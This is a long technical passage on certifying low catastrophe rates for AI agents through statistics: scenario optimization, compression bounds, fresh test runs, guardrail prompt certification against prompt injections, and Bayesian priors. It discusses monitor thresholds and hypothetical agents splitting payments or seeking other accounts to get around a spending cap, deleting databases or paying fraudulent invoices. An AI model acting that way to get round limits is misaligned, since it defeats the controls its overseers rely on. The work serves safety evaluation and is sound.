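A team can sometimes save runs by treating each harm separately. For example, it might tune a spending cap against fraud, a deletion cap against data loss and a recipient cap against leaks, where each harm depends only on its own cap. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2017) shows that a limit involving only some of the settings can have fewer support constraints, and so need fewer samples.

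Here each cap is a one-setting problem. The team needs 4,093 runs to certify 0.1% for each harm separately, with 95% confidence that all three limits hold. Treating the caps as one program with d = 3 takes 6,294 runs but certifies 0.1% for the three harms combined, so splitting them helps only if the company has a separate tolerance for each harm.

### Choosing among finished variants

If the team writes m complete variants of the agent before testing and deploys one with a clean record, the number of runs needed doesn't depend on convexity or d. A variant with V above ε has a clean record with probability below (1 − ε)^N, so the chance that at least one such variant has a clean record is below m(1 − ε)^N. This bound equals β when N is about ln(m/β)/ε.

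For ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, 20 variants need 5,989 runs each, and 1,000 variants need 9,899. The number of variants has little effect because the required number of runs grows only with its logarithm. The variants can differ in any way, including in their prompts and model weights, and can be tested on the same tasks.

Each variant needs its own runs, so testing all 20 takes 119,780 runs in total. It usually takes fewer runs to pick one variant after a small pilot and test only that one, on 2,995 fresh runs.

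The variants must also be finished before the test. An engineer who reads the test transcripts and rewrites the prompt is choosing from every prompt they might have written. If the prompt has 500 tokens and each can take 100,000 values, m is 100,000^500, and the formula requires about 5.8 million runs, which is too many to be practical.

Yes-or-no settings fall in between. An agent with b of them has 2^b variants, so each one adds about 693 runs to the requirement at ε = 0.1%. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues extend the scenario approach to some optimization problems that mix yes-or-no and continuous settings. The number of samples their bound requires also grows linearly with the number of yes-or-no settings, whereas in an earlier result it grew exponentially.

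### The replay condition

To use a scenario program, the team must know, for each recorded run, every choice of settings that would have kept it clean. The team ran the agent under only one choice, so it must be able to work out from the records what would have happened under all the others. This requirement can be called the replay condition.

*A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) notes that the sampled cases can be recorded observations from an unknown distribution. In the paper's example, each observation is a point, and anyone can check whether a given curve passes near it. A recorded run of an agent is harder to reuse, because the agent's next action depends on what has happened so far in the run.

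The spending cap can meet the replay condition, but only if the agent doesn't know the cap. Until it reaches the cap, the agent then behaves as it would without one, so the record up to that point is valid for any cap. If the instructions mention a limit of $500, the agent may plan around it from the first step.

The run also has to end when the agent reaches the cap. If the software instead returns an error message and lets the agent continue, the agent may split the payment in two or look for another account, and the team cannot tell from runs recorded without the error what it would do. Finally, the team has to record its runs with the cap at the highest value it might choose, because a run that ended at $500 does not show what the agent would have done under a $1,000 cap.

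Ending a run can also cause harm. An agent stopped between two linked transfers may leave a customer's money missing. In such a run, a cap of $200 might be safe, a cap of $500 might interrupt the transfers, and a cap of $800 might be safe again. The set of safe caps then has a gap, so it is no longer convex.

Limits on steps or running time can meet the condition in the same way. A monitor's threshold for ending a run can too, provided the monitor only observes the run until then. Zhu and Han's guardrail classifier also meets the condition, because the same recorded prompt can be classified again with different settings, although attackers may change their prompts in response to the new settings.

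Changes to the prompt or model weights fail the condition. A different prompt can change the agent's first sentence, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that small early differences grow into different strategies. The old transcripts are then almost no evidence of how the new agent will behave. Removing a tool has the same effect if the agent can see its list of tools. After any of these changes, the team has to run the agent again and use the formula for finished variants.

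### When no setting prevents every violation

A scenario program may have no solution. If the team also counts leaked passwords as violations, for example, the agent may leak one in a test run without spending any money. No spending cap would have prevented that, so the team would have no settings to certify.

The possibility that the program has no solution can weaken the guarantee even when a solution exists. Calafiore shows that a program without a solution can have d + 1 support constraints. If the team cannot rule out such programs in advance, the sum has to run to i = d instead of d − 1, as though the agent had one more setting.

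Campi and Garatti had stated, without a full proof, that the original sum would still work. Calafiore gives a small counterexample, which can be restated for an agent that moves a database under a time limit. In half of all runs, stopping the agent before minute 20 corrupts the data, and in the other half, the agent deletes the original database if it runs past minute 10. The team records two runs and picks the shortest time limit that suits both.

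Half the time the two runs are of different types, and no limit works. The other half of the time the team finds a limit, but it fails on every run of the other type, so V is 50%. The team therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with a limit whose V exceeds 40%. The original formula would bound this chance at 36%, which is too low. With the extra term, the bound is 84%, which is correct.

For a time limit like this one, certifying 0.1% takes 4,742 runs instead of 2,995. The spending cap doesn't need the extra term, because every run restricts it from the same side. More generally, a team can avoid the problem by making sure the program always has a solution, even a useless one. For example, it can include a monitor setting that gives every action 100 points and so stops the agent at once.

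### Discarding runs

A single odd run can push the cap so low that the agent is no longer useful. Suppose that in one run the agent's first payment was a fraudulent $40 invoice, and that in every other run with fraud, the total was at least $2,600 once the first fraudulent invoice was included. The program sets the cap at $39.99. Without the odd run, the cap would be $2,599.99.

The team may leave the odd run out if it accounts for doing so. Campi and Garatti prove in their 2011 paper that after discarding k of the N runs, the tuned settings satisfy

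P(V > ε) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), with the sum running from i = 0 to k + d − 1

Calafiore proves essentially the same bound. The team can use any rule to choose which runs to discard, including trial and error, but the final settings must fail on every discarded run. A cap of $2,599.99 fails on the run with the $40 invoice, so the condition holds.

With one setting, the factor in front of the sum is 1, and the bound is the same as for a fixed agent with k violations. Discarding one run therefore raises the requirement for the spending cap from 2,995 runs to 4,742. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) works through a one-setting example of this kind, in which the formula is exact.

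The factor increases the required number of runs more when there are more settings. It is needed because the team can look at all the runs before deciding which to drop. For ten settings, discarding one run raises the requirement from 15,702 runs to about 21,400, and discarding ten raises it to about 49,800. Romao and colleagues remove the factor by restricting how the team discards runs. The team solves the program, removes a batch of d runs that includes those that determine the solution, and solves it again. Under this rule, discarding ten runs with ten settings requires only 27,875 runs. Cannon (2017) chooses the runs to discard at random, which also gives tighter bounds than choosing them optimally or greedily.

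An example in Campi and Garatti's 2011 paper shows how much more useful a result can become when a few cases are discarded. They fit a curved band, defined by five adjustable numbers, around 2,000 data points. With every point inside, the band is 6.08 wide, and at most 1.7% of new points will fall outside it. Discarding ten points narrows the band to 4.32 and raises the limit to 3.1%. Discarding 90 narrows it to 2.06 and raises the limit to 9.7%.

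They compare ten such bands before choosing one, so they add up the error probabilities of all ten. Since each β is one in ten billion, the total is still only one in a billion. This addition matters more for a team working at 95% confidence. If it wants to see the caps for zero, one and two discarded runs before it decides, it has to divide its 5% error probability among the three.

Discarding a run also means deploying the agent with settings known to fail on that run. The team with the $2,599.99 cap has a recording of the agent paying a fraudulent invoice that this cap would have let through. The company may accept that for a $40 invoice, but it probably should not if the discarded run ended with a deleted production database, whatever limit the formula gives.

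## Reducing the cost of tuning

The scenario theorem does not help a team that fine-tunes a language model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and each weight counts as a setting. The required number of runs grows roughly as d/ε, so certifying a failure rate below 0.1% for a model with a billion weights would take about a trillion runs. The theorem also requires convexity, which fails here because averaging the weights of two safe models can produce an unsafe one.

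Treating every possible model as a finished variant requires even more runs, because the number of runs then grows with the length of the model's description. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents this classical result. A model with a billion weights at 16 bits each has a description of 16 billion bits and would need about 11 trillion runs.

A guarantee that needs fewer test runs may still be possible. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) proves that tuning can come with a guarantee even when the usual measures of complexity are infinite. One of its examples is a convex program with only two settings.

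To get a usable certificate, a team can count the runs that affected the result, test the finished agent on fresh runs, or write a short list of candidates and choose among them with held-out data.

### Counting support rollouts after tuning

The theorem assumes the worst case, in which there are as many support rollouts as settings. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, instead set the limit after tuning, from the number of support rollouts, k, that the team finds. The limit ε(k) is the value of ε that solves

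C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N − k) = β/(N + 1) × Σ C(m, k) (1 − ε)^(m − k), with the sum running from m = k to N

The example is the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The program chooses 101 numbers, but only 28 points were support constraints. With β at one in a million, the theorem's limit on the chance that a new point falls outside the sphere is 15.17%, and the wait-and-judge limit is 6.71%. The true chance was 3.67%. The limit held in all 500 repetitions.

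If the team had known beforehand that there would always be 28 support constraints, the limit would have been 5.97%. The limit is higher when the team only observes the number afterward, because the number can be small by luck. Campi and Garatti note that a simple solution to a complex problem has a weaker guarantee than a solution to a simple problem.

For an agent, the reduction can be much larger. Suppose the point-counting monitor described earlier has a separate value for each of 1,000 kinds of action. The team tunes it on 10,680 recorded runs, of which three contain a violation, and all three are support rollouts. At 95% confidence, the theorem's limit is 9.8%, but the wait-and-judge limit is 0.1%.

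The 2016 result still requires convexity. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) removed that condition with a simpler but looser formula:

ε(k) = 1 − (β/(N × C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k))

To derive the formula, suppose the team tunes on only k of the N runs and gets an agent with V above ε. The chance that this agent has no violation on the other N − k runs is below (1 − ε)^(N − k). There are C(N, k) ways to pick the k runs, so the chance that at least one choice produces an agent with V above ε and no violation on the other runs is below C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N − k). The formula sets this bound equal to β/N because k can take N values, from 0 to N − 1, and each gets an equal share of β.

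For the monitor, this formula gives 0.36%. For the sphere it gives 13.9%, only slightly better than the theorem.

Garatti and Campi, in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, then showed that the main wait-and-judge results also hold without convexity. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, removed the need for an optimization program. Their theory covers any procedure whose result depends on a subset of the runs, called the compressed set, whose size is k. The equation is almost the same as the one from 2016, with N in place of N + 1 and a sum that stops at N − 1.

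The procedure must have a property called preference, which means that the team would have selected the same compressed set if it had started without some or all of the other runs. The spending cap has this property because the run with the smallest total in the whole record also has the smallest total in any part of the record that includes it.

The 2023 theory also handles ties for the lowest total, which the 2016 result excludes by assumption. If two runs tie at $2,600, deleting either one leaves the cap unchanged, so neither is a support rollout, even though the cap depends on them. Under the 2023 theory, the compressed set contains one of the two runs, so k is 1.

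The table shows how many runs a team needs to certify 0.1% at 95% confidence.

| Runs that determine the result, k | Theorem, if the program has only k settings | Compression bound (2023) | Simpler non-convex bound (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4,510 | 12,420 |
| 1 | 2,995 | 6,850 | 23,080 |
| 3 | 6,294 | 10,680 | 43,950 |
| 10 | 15,702 | 21,790 | 116,130 |

The compression bound probably leaves little room for further improvement of this kind. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that its confidence level cannot be raised using preference alone. They construct a procedure that sorts N random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps them, starting with the smallest, as long as each is below a threshold slightly above the bound. If the procedure stops before keeping all N, the bound is slightly too low, and the probability of this can be made arbitrarily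 close to β.

A different formula can still give a tighter bound when k is large. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) proves that the risk is at most k/N plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√N, whereas the margin of the 2023 bound can shrink slightly more slowly. The improvement matters little for rare catastrophes, because at 10,680 runs 1/√N is about 1%, ten times the limit that the 2023 bound gives when k is 3.

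### Making a fine-tuned model depend on few runs

These bounds don't help with ordinary fine-tuning. Each training run slightly changes the weights, so removing any run would produce a different model, and k is therefore close to N.

Pick-to-Learn, described in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), changes the training so that k can be small. The team starts with a model chosen without looking at the data, tests it on every example, and moves the example with the worst result into a training set. It then trains the model on that set, tests it on the remaining examples, and moves the worst one into the set. The team repeats this until the model makes no errors on the remaining examples. The number of weights does not matter, because the final model depends only on the k examples in the training set.

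Garatti and Campi explain that a team may relax the stopping rule and leave some errors uncorrected if it adds their number to k. With eight examples in the compressed set and errors on three others, k is 11.

For an agent, each example is a task with its environment, and every test of a new version needs new rollouts. If the team ends up training on ten tasks, it needs 21,790 tasks to certify a bound of 0.1%, and the last round alone takes 21,780 rollouts. Pick-to-Learn therefore makes more sense for an image classifier, where data may be scarce and testing takes little compute.

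The method also requires each version of the agent to give the same result every time it attempts a given task. If the agent deletes a database on one attempt and not on the next, the team could pick different tasks when it repeats the procedure, and preference fails. In principle, the team can store the random numbers with each task and replay them. This is difficult with a hosted model, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that results vary even at temperature zero.

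### Testing the frozen agent on fresh runs

The team can usually reduce the number of test runs by tuning the agent however it likes, freezing the weights, prompt and tools, and then testing the agent on new runs. The formula for a clean record then applies again. Certifying a violation rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 new runs without a violation, however many settings the team tuned.

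Only the test runs have to be independent draws from the distribution stated in the certificate. For tuning, the team can train on synthetic tasks, hand-picked failures or attacks that would almost never occur in use.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, show why the fresh runs are necessary. They fine-tune three language models under the constraint that at most 5% of 5,000 safety examples may get worse by more than a set amount. Because training enforces the constraint only on those examples, the 5% is not a certified limit for new ones. They also set aside 700 harmful prompts for evaluation. If a frozen model answered all 700 safely, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe answers to such prompts would be 0.43%, however it was trained.

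Splitting the data isn't always best, though. Suppose a team has 15,702 recorded runs and wants to tune ten settings that meet the replay condition and the theorem's other requirements. If it tunes on all the runs, it gets a certificate for 0.1%. If it tunes on 12,707 and tests on the other 2,995, the agent may fail the test. In the theorem's worst case, where there are always ten support rollouts, the agent passes only 12% of the time.

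A fresh test has the advantage when many runs shape the result. Garatti and Campi show that if k of N runs are in the compressed set, no valid limit based on k alone can be lower than k/N at confidence levels above 50%. With k = 100 and N = 20,000, the limit cannot be below 0.5%. The agent's true violation probability may be far lower. If it were 0.01%, the agent would pass a fresh 2,995-run test 74% of the time.

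A team can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) derives a limit from both the number of support constraints and the number of violations in a fresh test. If the team tunes on 8,000 runs and finds three support rollouts, this limit lets it certify 0.1% with about 1,560 clean fresh runs instead of 2,995. With fewer than about 4,900 tuning runs, the combined method needs more fresh runs than the simple test, so the team is better off ignoring the support rollouts.

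### Choosing a prompt on held-out data

Sometimes a team wants to use the test to choose among several candidates. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for a guardrail, a language model that reads a piece of text and answers "block" or "allow". The method tunes only the guardrail's prompt, to let through as much harmless text as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

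They divide each dataset at random into 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final check. Their simpler procedure, CPS, uses an automatic optimizer to write 20 prompts from the first part, then counts each prompt's missed attacks on the certification part and computes the Clopper-Pearson limit. The overall error probability of 10% is split equally among the 20 prompts, which gives each 0.5%. Among the prompts whose limit is low enough, CPS picks the one that lets through the largest share of the harmless text.

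The tests of CPS used two guardrail models and two datasets of prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions), with limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the share of attacks missed. CPS found a certifiable prompt in eight of these 12 settings, and all eight stayed within their limits on the final check. With a 10% limit on the larger dataset, for example, CPS chose a prompt for GPT-4o mini that missed 6% of attacks and allowed 84% of harmless text. The starting prompt missed 60% of attacks.

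Small certification sets explain some of the failures. One dataset had only 149 attacks for certification. At an error probability of 0.5% per prompt, a prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still be certified as missing no more than 10% of attacks.

Their other procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to the certification results. In each of 20 rounds, it tries to make one prompt miss fewer attacks and another allow more harmless text. The language model that does the rewriting sees examples only from the training part. CRISP consults the certification attacks through a filter called Guess-and-Check, which works as follows:

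1. It computes a limit from the training data. If this is too high, it rejects the prompt without looking at the certification data.
2. Otherwise, it computes a limit from the certification data as well. If the training limit is the higher of the two, it reports only the training limit.
3. If the training limit turns out to be too optimistic, it reports a rounded result from the certification data and charges this against a budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

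Because so little information gets through, the guarantee still holds when the same data are used repeatedly. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the larger dataset. CRISP certified a prompt 49 times with a 20% limit and all 50 times with a 30% limit. Every certified prompt met its limit on the final check. On average, the prompts missed 9% of attacks under the 20% limit and 15% under the 30% limit.

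These limits are far above what a team would want for a catastrophe. The larger dataset has 903 attacks for certification, so even a prompt that caught all of them could not get a limit below 0.59% from CPS. A limit of 0.1% would take 5,296 attacks with no misses. That is practical for a guardrail, because the same recorded attacks can be used to test all 20 prompts and each verdict takes one short model call. An agent would have to repeat every task for each prompt.

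### Fixing the agent and testing it again

Teams rarely write all their candidates in advance. More often, the agent commits a violation (in run 1,800, say), an engineer reads the transcript and changes the prompt, and the team continues testing.

The change creates a new agent, so the 1,799 clean runs before the violation no longer count. The team also has to account for the number of attempts, as it would when choosing among finished variants. With a 5% error probability in each of ten rounds, the chance of certifying an unsafe agent can reach about 40%.

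To keep the overall error probability at β, a team that allows up to R rounds can give each round β/R, so each round requires as many clean runs as testing one of R finished variants. For ten rounds at ε = 0.1% and β = 5%, an agent must complete 5,296 clean runs to pass a round. Ten full rounds would take 52,960 runs, but a round can end at its first violation. If the first nine agents each have a violation probability of 0.5%, they fail after about 200 runs on average, and all ten rounds take about 7,100 runs if the tenth agent passes.

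If the team doesn't know how many rounds it will need, it can use half of β for the first round, a quarter for the second, and so on. The first round then takes 3,688 clean runs, and each later round takes about 693 more than the one before. Most teams would do better to debug on separate runs and start a certification round only when they expect the agent to pass.

*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) analyses a formal version of this loop. Each round solves a scenario program on N new samples and tests the solution on another set of new samples. The loop repeats until the share of violations in the test is low enough.

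This loop can run indefinitely without using up β, because the scenario theorem guarantees a minimum chance that each round ends in acceptance. Calafiore bounds the chance of ending with a bad solution by multiplying the chance that a single round accepts one by an upper limit on the expected number of rounds. An engineer who edits prompts has no such minimum, because every edit might leave the agent bad. In that case, repeating the loop until an agent passed would eventually certify a bad one.

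In one of his examples, a program with 11 settings needs 10,440 samples to certify a bound of 0.5% with β at one in a trillion. In each round, the loop uses 2,000 samples to solve the program and 63,000 to test the solution. It finished in 1.27 rounds on average and reduced the computing time from 2,790 seconds to 224, because testing a solution on simulated samples is much faster than optimizing over them. But it used about eight times as many samples as the single program, which would make it a bad choice for an agent team, whose main cost is the rollouts.

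The conditions are stricter if the team tests every version on the same tasks. Suppose an agent has a violation probability of 1% and commits violations on 30 of 2,995 tasks. An engineer could make it refuse exactly those 30 tasks. It would then have no violations in the next test, but its violation probability on new tasks would still be about 1%.

The number of test runs needed depends on what the engineer learns between rounds. If the team reports only that the agent failed, the engineer cannot fit the next version to particular tasks. The ten versions can then be treated as if they had been written in advance, so the requirement stays at 5,296 clean runs.

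If the engineer sees failing tasks, the loop resembles Pick-to-Learn, and each failing task counts toward k. In the example with 30 refused tasks, k is 30, and the compression bound gives a realistic limit of 1.6%. If the engineer sees only the worst failure in each round, k is at most nine after ten rounds, and certifying a limit of 0.1% takes about 20,300 tasks. The bound applies only if the agent's results are repeatable and each fix depends only on the failures the engineer has seen.

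Shang and You warn that their combined limit is also valid for only one round of design and testing, and that a team must not keep repeating the test until it gets a satisfactory result.

Reusing tasks saves the work of writing new ones, but it does not save rollouts, because each new version has to attempt every task again. If a team can generate tasks easily, it should draw new ones for each round.

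## Confidence, tolerated risk and the scale of deployment

Raising confidence requires far fewer additional test runs than lowering the tolerated risk. Halving the tolerated risk ε doubles the number of runs, while halving β, which raises confidence, adds only 693 to the 2,995 runs that a fixed agent needs at ε = 0.1%.

The table gives N × ε for small ε, so dividing an entry by ε gives the number of runs. The first row also applies to a fixed agent that showed no catastrophic behavior in its test runs.

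| Tuned settings, d | N × ε for β = 5% | N × ε for β = one in a million | Increase in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 15.7 | 32.7 | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 117.0 | 154.9 | 1.3 times |

N × ε is also the expected number of violations in N runs if the agent's violation probability is exactly ε. When that number is three, the chance of seeing no violations is 5%. Each further expected violation divides that chance by about 2.7, so N grows only with ln(1/β). With 100 tuned settings, most of the runs are needed to account for the tuning, so raising the confidence adds relatively few.

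For a fixed agent and ε = 0.1%, 13,809 clean runs reduce β from 5% to one in a million, a factor of 50,000. Reducing ε by the same factor at 95% confidence would take about 150 million runs. A claim of 99.9999% confidence can sound much stronger than it is, because it may still allow a catastrophe in one run in 1,000. The same 13,809 runs also support a limit of one in 4,600 at 95% confidence, which is probably a more useful claim.

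### From one run to a whole deployment

The limit ε applies to a single run. If the agent makes M independent runs in use, the chance of at least one violation is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^M

If each run has a probability ε = 0.1% of catastrophic behavior, the chance of at least one catastrophic run is 1% over ten runs, 9.5% over 100, 63% over 1,000 and 95% over 3,000. The deployment horizon, M, is the total number of runs across all customers. If 1,000 companies each use an agent 20 times a day, the total reaches a million runs in 50 days.

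Suppose the developer accepts at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in those million runs. Solving 1 − (1 − ε)^1,000,000 = 1% gives a per-run probability ε of about one in 100 million. Certifying that limit at 95% confidence takes about 298 million test runs without a catastrophe. At ten minutes a run, 100 copies of the agent would need 57 years, and finishing within a month would take about 68,000 copies.

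The size of the deployment cancels out of the ratio between testing and use. If δ is the accepted chance of any violation over the whole deployment, then ε is about δ/M and N is about ln(1/β)/ε, so

N/M ≈ ln(1/β)/δ

For 95% confidence and a total risk of δ = 1%, the team needs about 300 test runs for each deployed run, whether the agent will make 100 runs or a billion. Accepting a total risk of 10% reduces the ratio to 28, and accepting 50% reduces it to 4.3. If the team tuned ten settings on the test runs, 15.7 replaces ln(1/β), and the ratio for δ = 1% rises to about 1,560.

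If the test is as long as the deployment and no catastrophic failure occurs in it, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the deployment has at least a 5% chance of finishing without one.

The ratio is discouraging for a mass-market product, since testing the agent would take 300 times as much computing power as customers use to run it. It is manageable for an agent that runs rarely. An agent that closes one company's books each month for ten years makes 120 runs, and bounding its total risk below 1% takes about 35,800 clean test runs. At ten minutes per run, 100 copies could finish them in two and a half days.

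Whoever carries the risk usually cares about the total across all runs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists insurers, certifiers, the people who approve deployments and courts that allocate liability as institutions that need a stated risk before an agent acts. An insurer that covers an agent for a year needs a limit on the total risk from that year's runs, which it can't calculate from a per-run figure without M.

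### The precedents in software and driverless cars

Engineers reached these limits decades ago with aircraft software. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flying hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why the required rate is so low. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The 10% figure implies that the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in total. Demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, about 28 times that total.

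Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. They thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies. AI developers can run thousands of copies of an agent, but their customers can too, so cheap copying does not improve the ratio of testing to use.

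Butler and Finelli also examined whether a team could extrapolate from its progress in debugging. They fitted a trend to one program's failure rate as programmers removed its first six bugs. Extended further, the trend reached the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Likewise, if an AI developer's agents become ten times safer with each version, the trend may well continue, but checking it takes ten times as many runs each time.

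*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares driverless cars with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

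Using human drivers as the benchmark makes the test for cars much shorter relative to their use. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a test of 275 million miles covers less than 0.01% of one year's driving. But if cars that only just met the limit did all that driving, they would kill about 32,700 people a year, roughly as many as human drivers do. A developer who wants to avoid even one catastrophe therefore cannot use a benchmark like this.

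In their 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli saw two options, weakening the requirement or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini's paper of the same year suggested designing the surrounding system so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety cases from relying on critical software to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. An agent can meet a limit of that size with 29,956 clean runs, which is enough if separate safeguards such as backups and human approval cover the rest of the risk.

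Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate, in which some engineers had rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, while others cited the infeasibility of the tests as a reason to certify systems without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They consider it a benefit of the method that a calculation can show there is little ground for confidence. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what a team can show depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues similarly that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in many others.

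By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini observed that doubts about the test harness and the scoring then matter more than the number of tests. Reducing β is therefore worthwhile only up to a point. If there is a 1% chance that a bug in the scoring code hides every violation, a certificate with β at one in a million is far less reliable than it looks.

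### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of safety

Suppose a laboratory's agents come in two types, with violation probabilities of 0.01% and 0.2%. The laboratory tests each agent on 2,995 runs and certifies those with no violations as "V ≤ 0.1% at 95% confidence". The safer type passes 74% of the time and the riskier type 0.25% of the time. If the laboratory builds equal numbers of both, an agent that passes has a 99.7% probability of being the safer type. If 99 out of 100 agents are the riskier type, that probability is only 75%, although the certificate is the same.

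To calculate the probability that a particular agent is below the limit, the team also has to estimate how likely that was before the test. In Bayesian statistics, this starting belief is the prior, and updating it with the test results gives the posterior.

A team that wants to assume as little as possible might start with a flat prior, which treats every value of V between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N clean runs, the posterior probability that V ≤ ε is then 1 − (1 − ε)^(N + 1), so 2,994 clean runs give a 95% probability that V is at most 0.1%. Almost exactly the same number of runs is needed for 95% confidence, which may be why people often treat confidence and posterior probability as the same. But the flat prior is a strange belief, because it implies, before any testing, a 50% chance that the agent causes a catastrophe in more than half of its runs.

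Under the same prior, the chance of at least one violation in the next M runs is M/(N + M + 1). After N clean runs, the agent has an even chance of completing another N + 1 without a violation. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same rule for hours of operation. They also considered an observer with a more optimistic prior, who concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that the system has an even chance of surviving a million. That observer had to put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by only 4.2 percentage points.

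Frequentist confidence needs no prior, so a developer and a regulator who disagree about an agent can still agree on how often an agent above the limit would pass. But they can't work out from the confidence level alone how likely this agent is to cause a catastrophe, which they need to know when deciding whether to deploy it. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability and can include evidence from outside the test. With few or no violations, though, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a developer has an incentive to choose a favourable one.

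### Conservative Bayesian inference

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) try to keep the advantages of a prior without specifying a complete one. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 80% sure that V is at most 0.01%". It then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable posterior.

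Let g be the level that the developers aimed for and θ the prior confidence that they achieved it. For a limit ε above g, a record of N clean runs gives

P(V ≤ ε) ≥ θ(1 − g)^N / (θ(1 − g)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^N)

In this worst case, a good agent's violation probability is exactly g and a bad agent's is just above ε, so the two are as hard to tell apart as possible. With θ = 80%, g = 0.01% and ε = 0.1%, the team needs 1,731 clean runs for a 95% probability that V ≤ ε. With θ = 50%, it needs 3,270, more than the ordinary certificate requires.

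A complete prior that fits the same stated belief can give a very different result. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for convenience. The one with parameters 1 and 16,094 also puts an 80% probability on V ≤ 0.01%. But it leaves only one chance in ten million that V exceeds 0.1%, so the team would reach its 95% confidence without any test runs. The team's stated belief doesn't justify that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues warn against this kind of unintended assumption when a test produces few or no failures.

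The method can also handle violations, but only if V has a lower bound. Without one, the worst-case prior would include good agents that never commit violations, and a single violation would rule them out. In the example with θ = 80%, if V is at least one in a million, one violation raises the requirement from 1,731 runs to about 8,470.

A team may also have reason to believe that a violation is impossible, for instance because the agent's account has no permission to delete data. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recommended treating evidence that a system will never fail separately from evidence that it rarely fails. The difference between never and rarely is large over a long deployment. The table shows how many clean test runs the million-run example needs under different starting beliefs. The first row's certificate limits the risk to 1% at 95% confidence, while the other rows give a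 1% posterior probability of any catastrophe.

| Belief before testing | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|
| None (certificate at 95% confidence) | 298 million |
| All values of V equally likely | 99 million |
| 50% that violations are impossible | 27 million |
| 90% that violations are impossible | 3.4 million |

In the last two rows, the remaining probability is assigned to the worst case, in which V is low enough for the agent to pass the test but high enough to cause trouble in deployment.

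Justifying the 90% is the hard part. If a developer's previous n agents were all safe in this sense, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is safe too. Nine safe agents would give 91%. But the developer would have to know that violations were impossible for all nine, and that the new agent is similar enough to them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of similarity for software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could make testing driverless cars feasible, but only for assessors who already have relatively high confidence in the car.

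The prior can also support a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe operation provides evidence for a larger one. With a 90% belief that violations are impossible, 34,200 clean test runs allow 10,000 deployed runs at a risk of at most 1%. If those are clean, the next stage can have about 12,900 runs. If every stage stays clean, the total number of deployed runs passes one million in the 14th. This takes a hundredth of the testing in the last row of the table, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the million runs can be as high as 8.7%, because each stage carries its own risk.

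Salako and Muhammad's own results concern records that lack detail, such as a car's log that counts a classifier's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even an analysis intended to be conservative can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion from such records. A team testing an agent should therefore record the kind of violation in each run as well as the total number.

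### How much evidence a clean record carries

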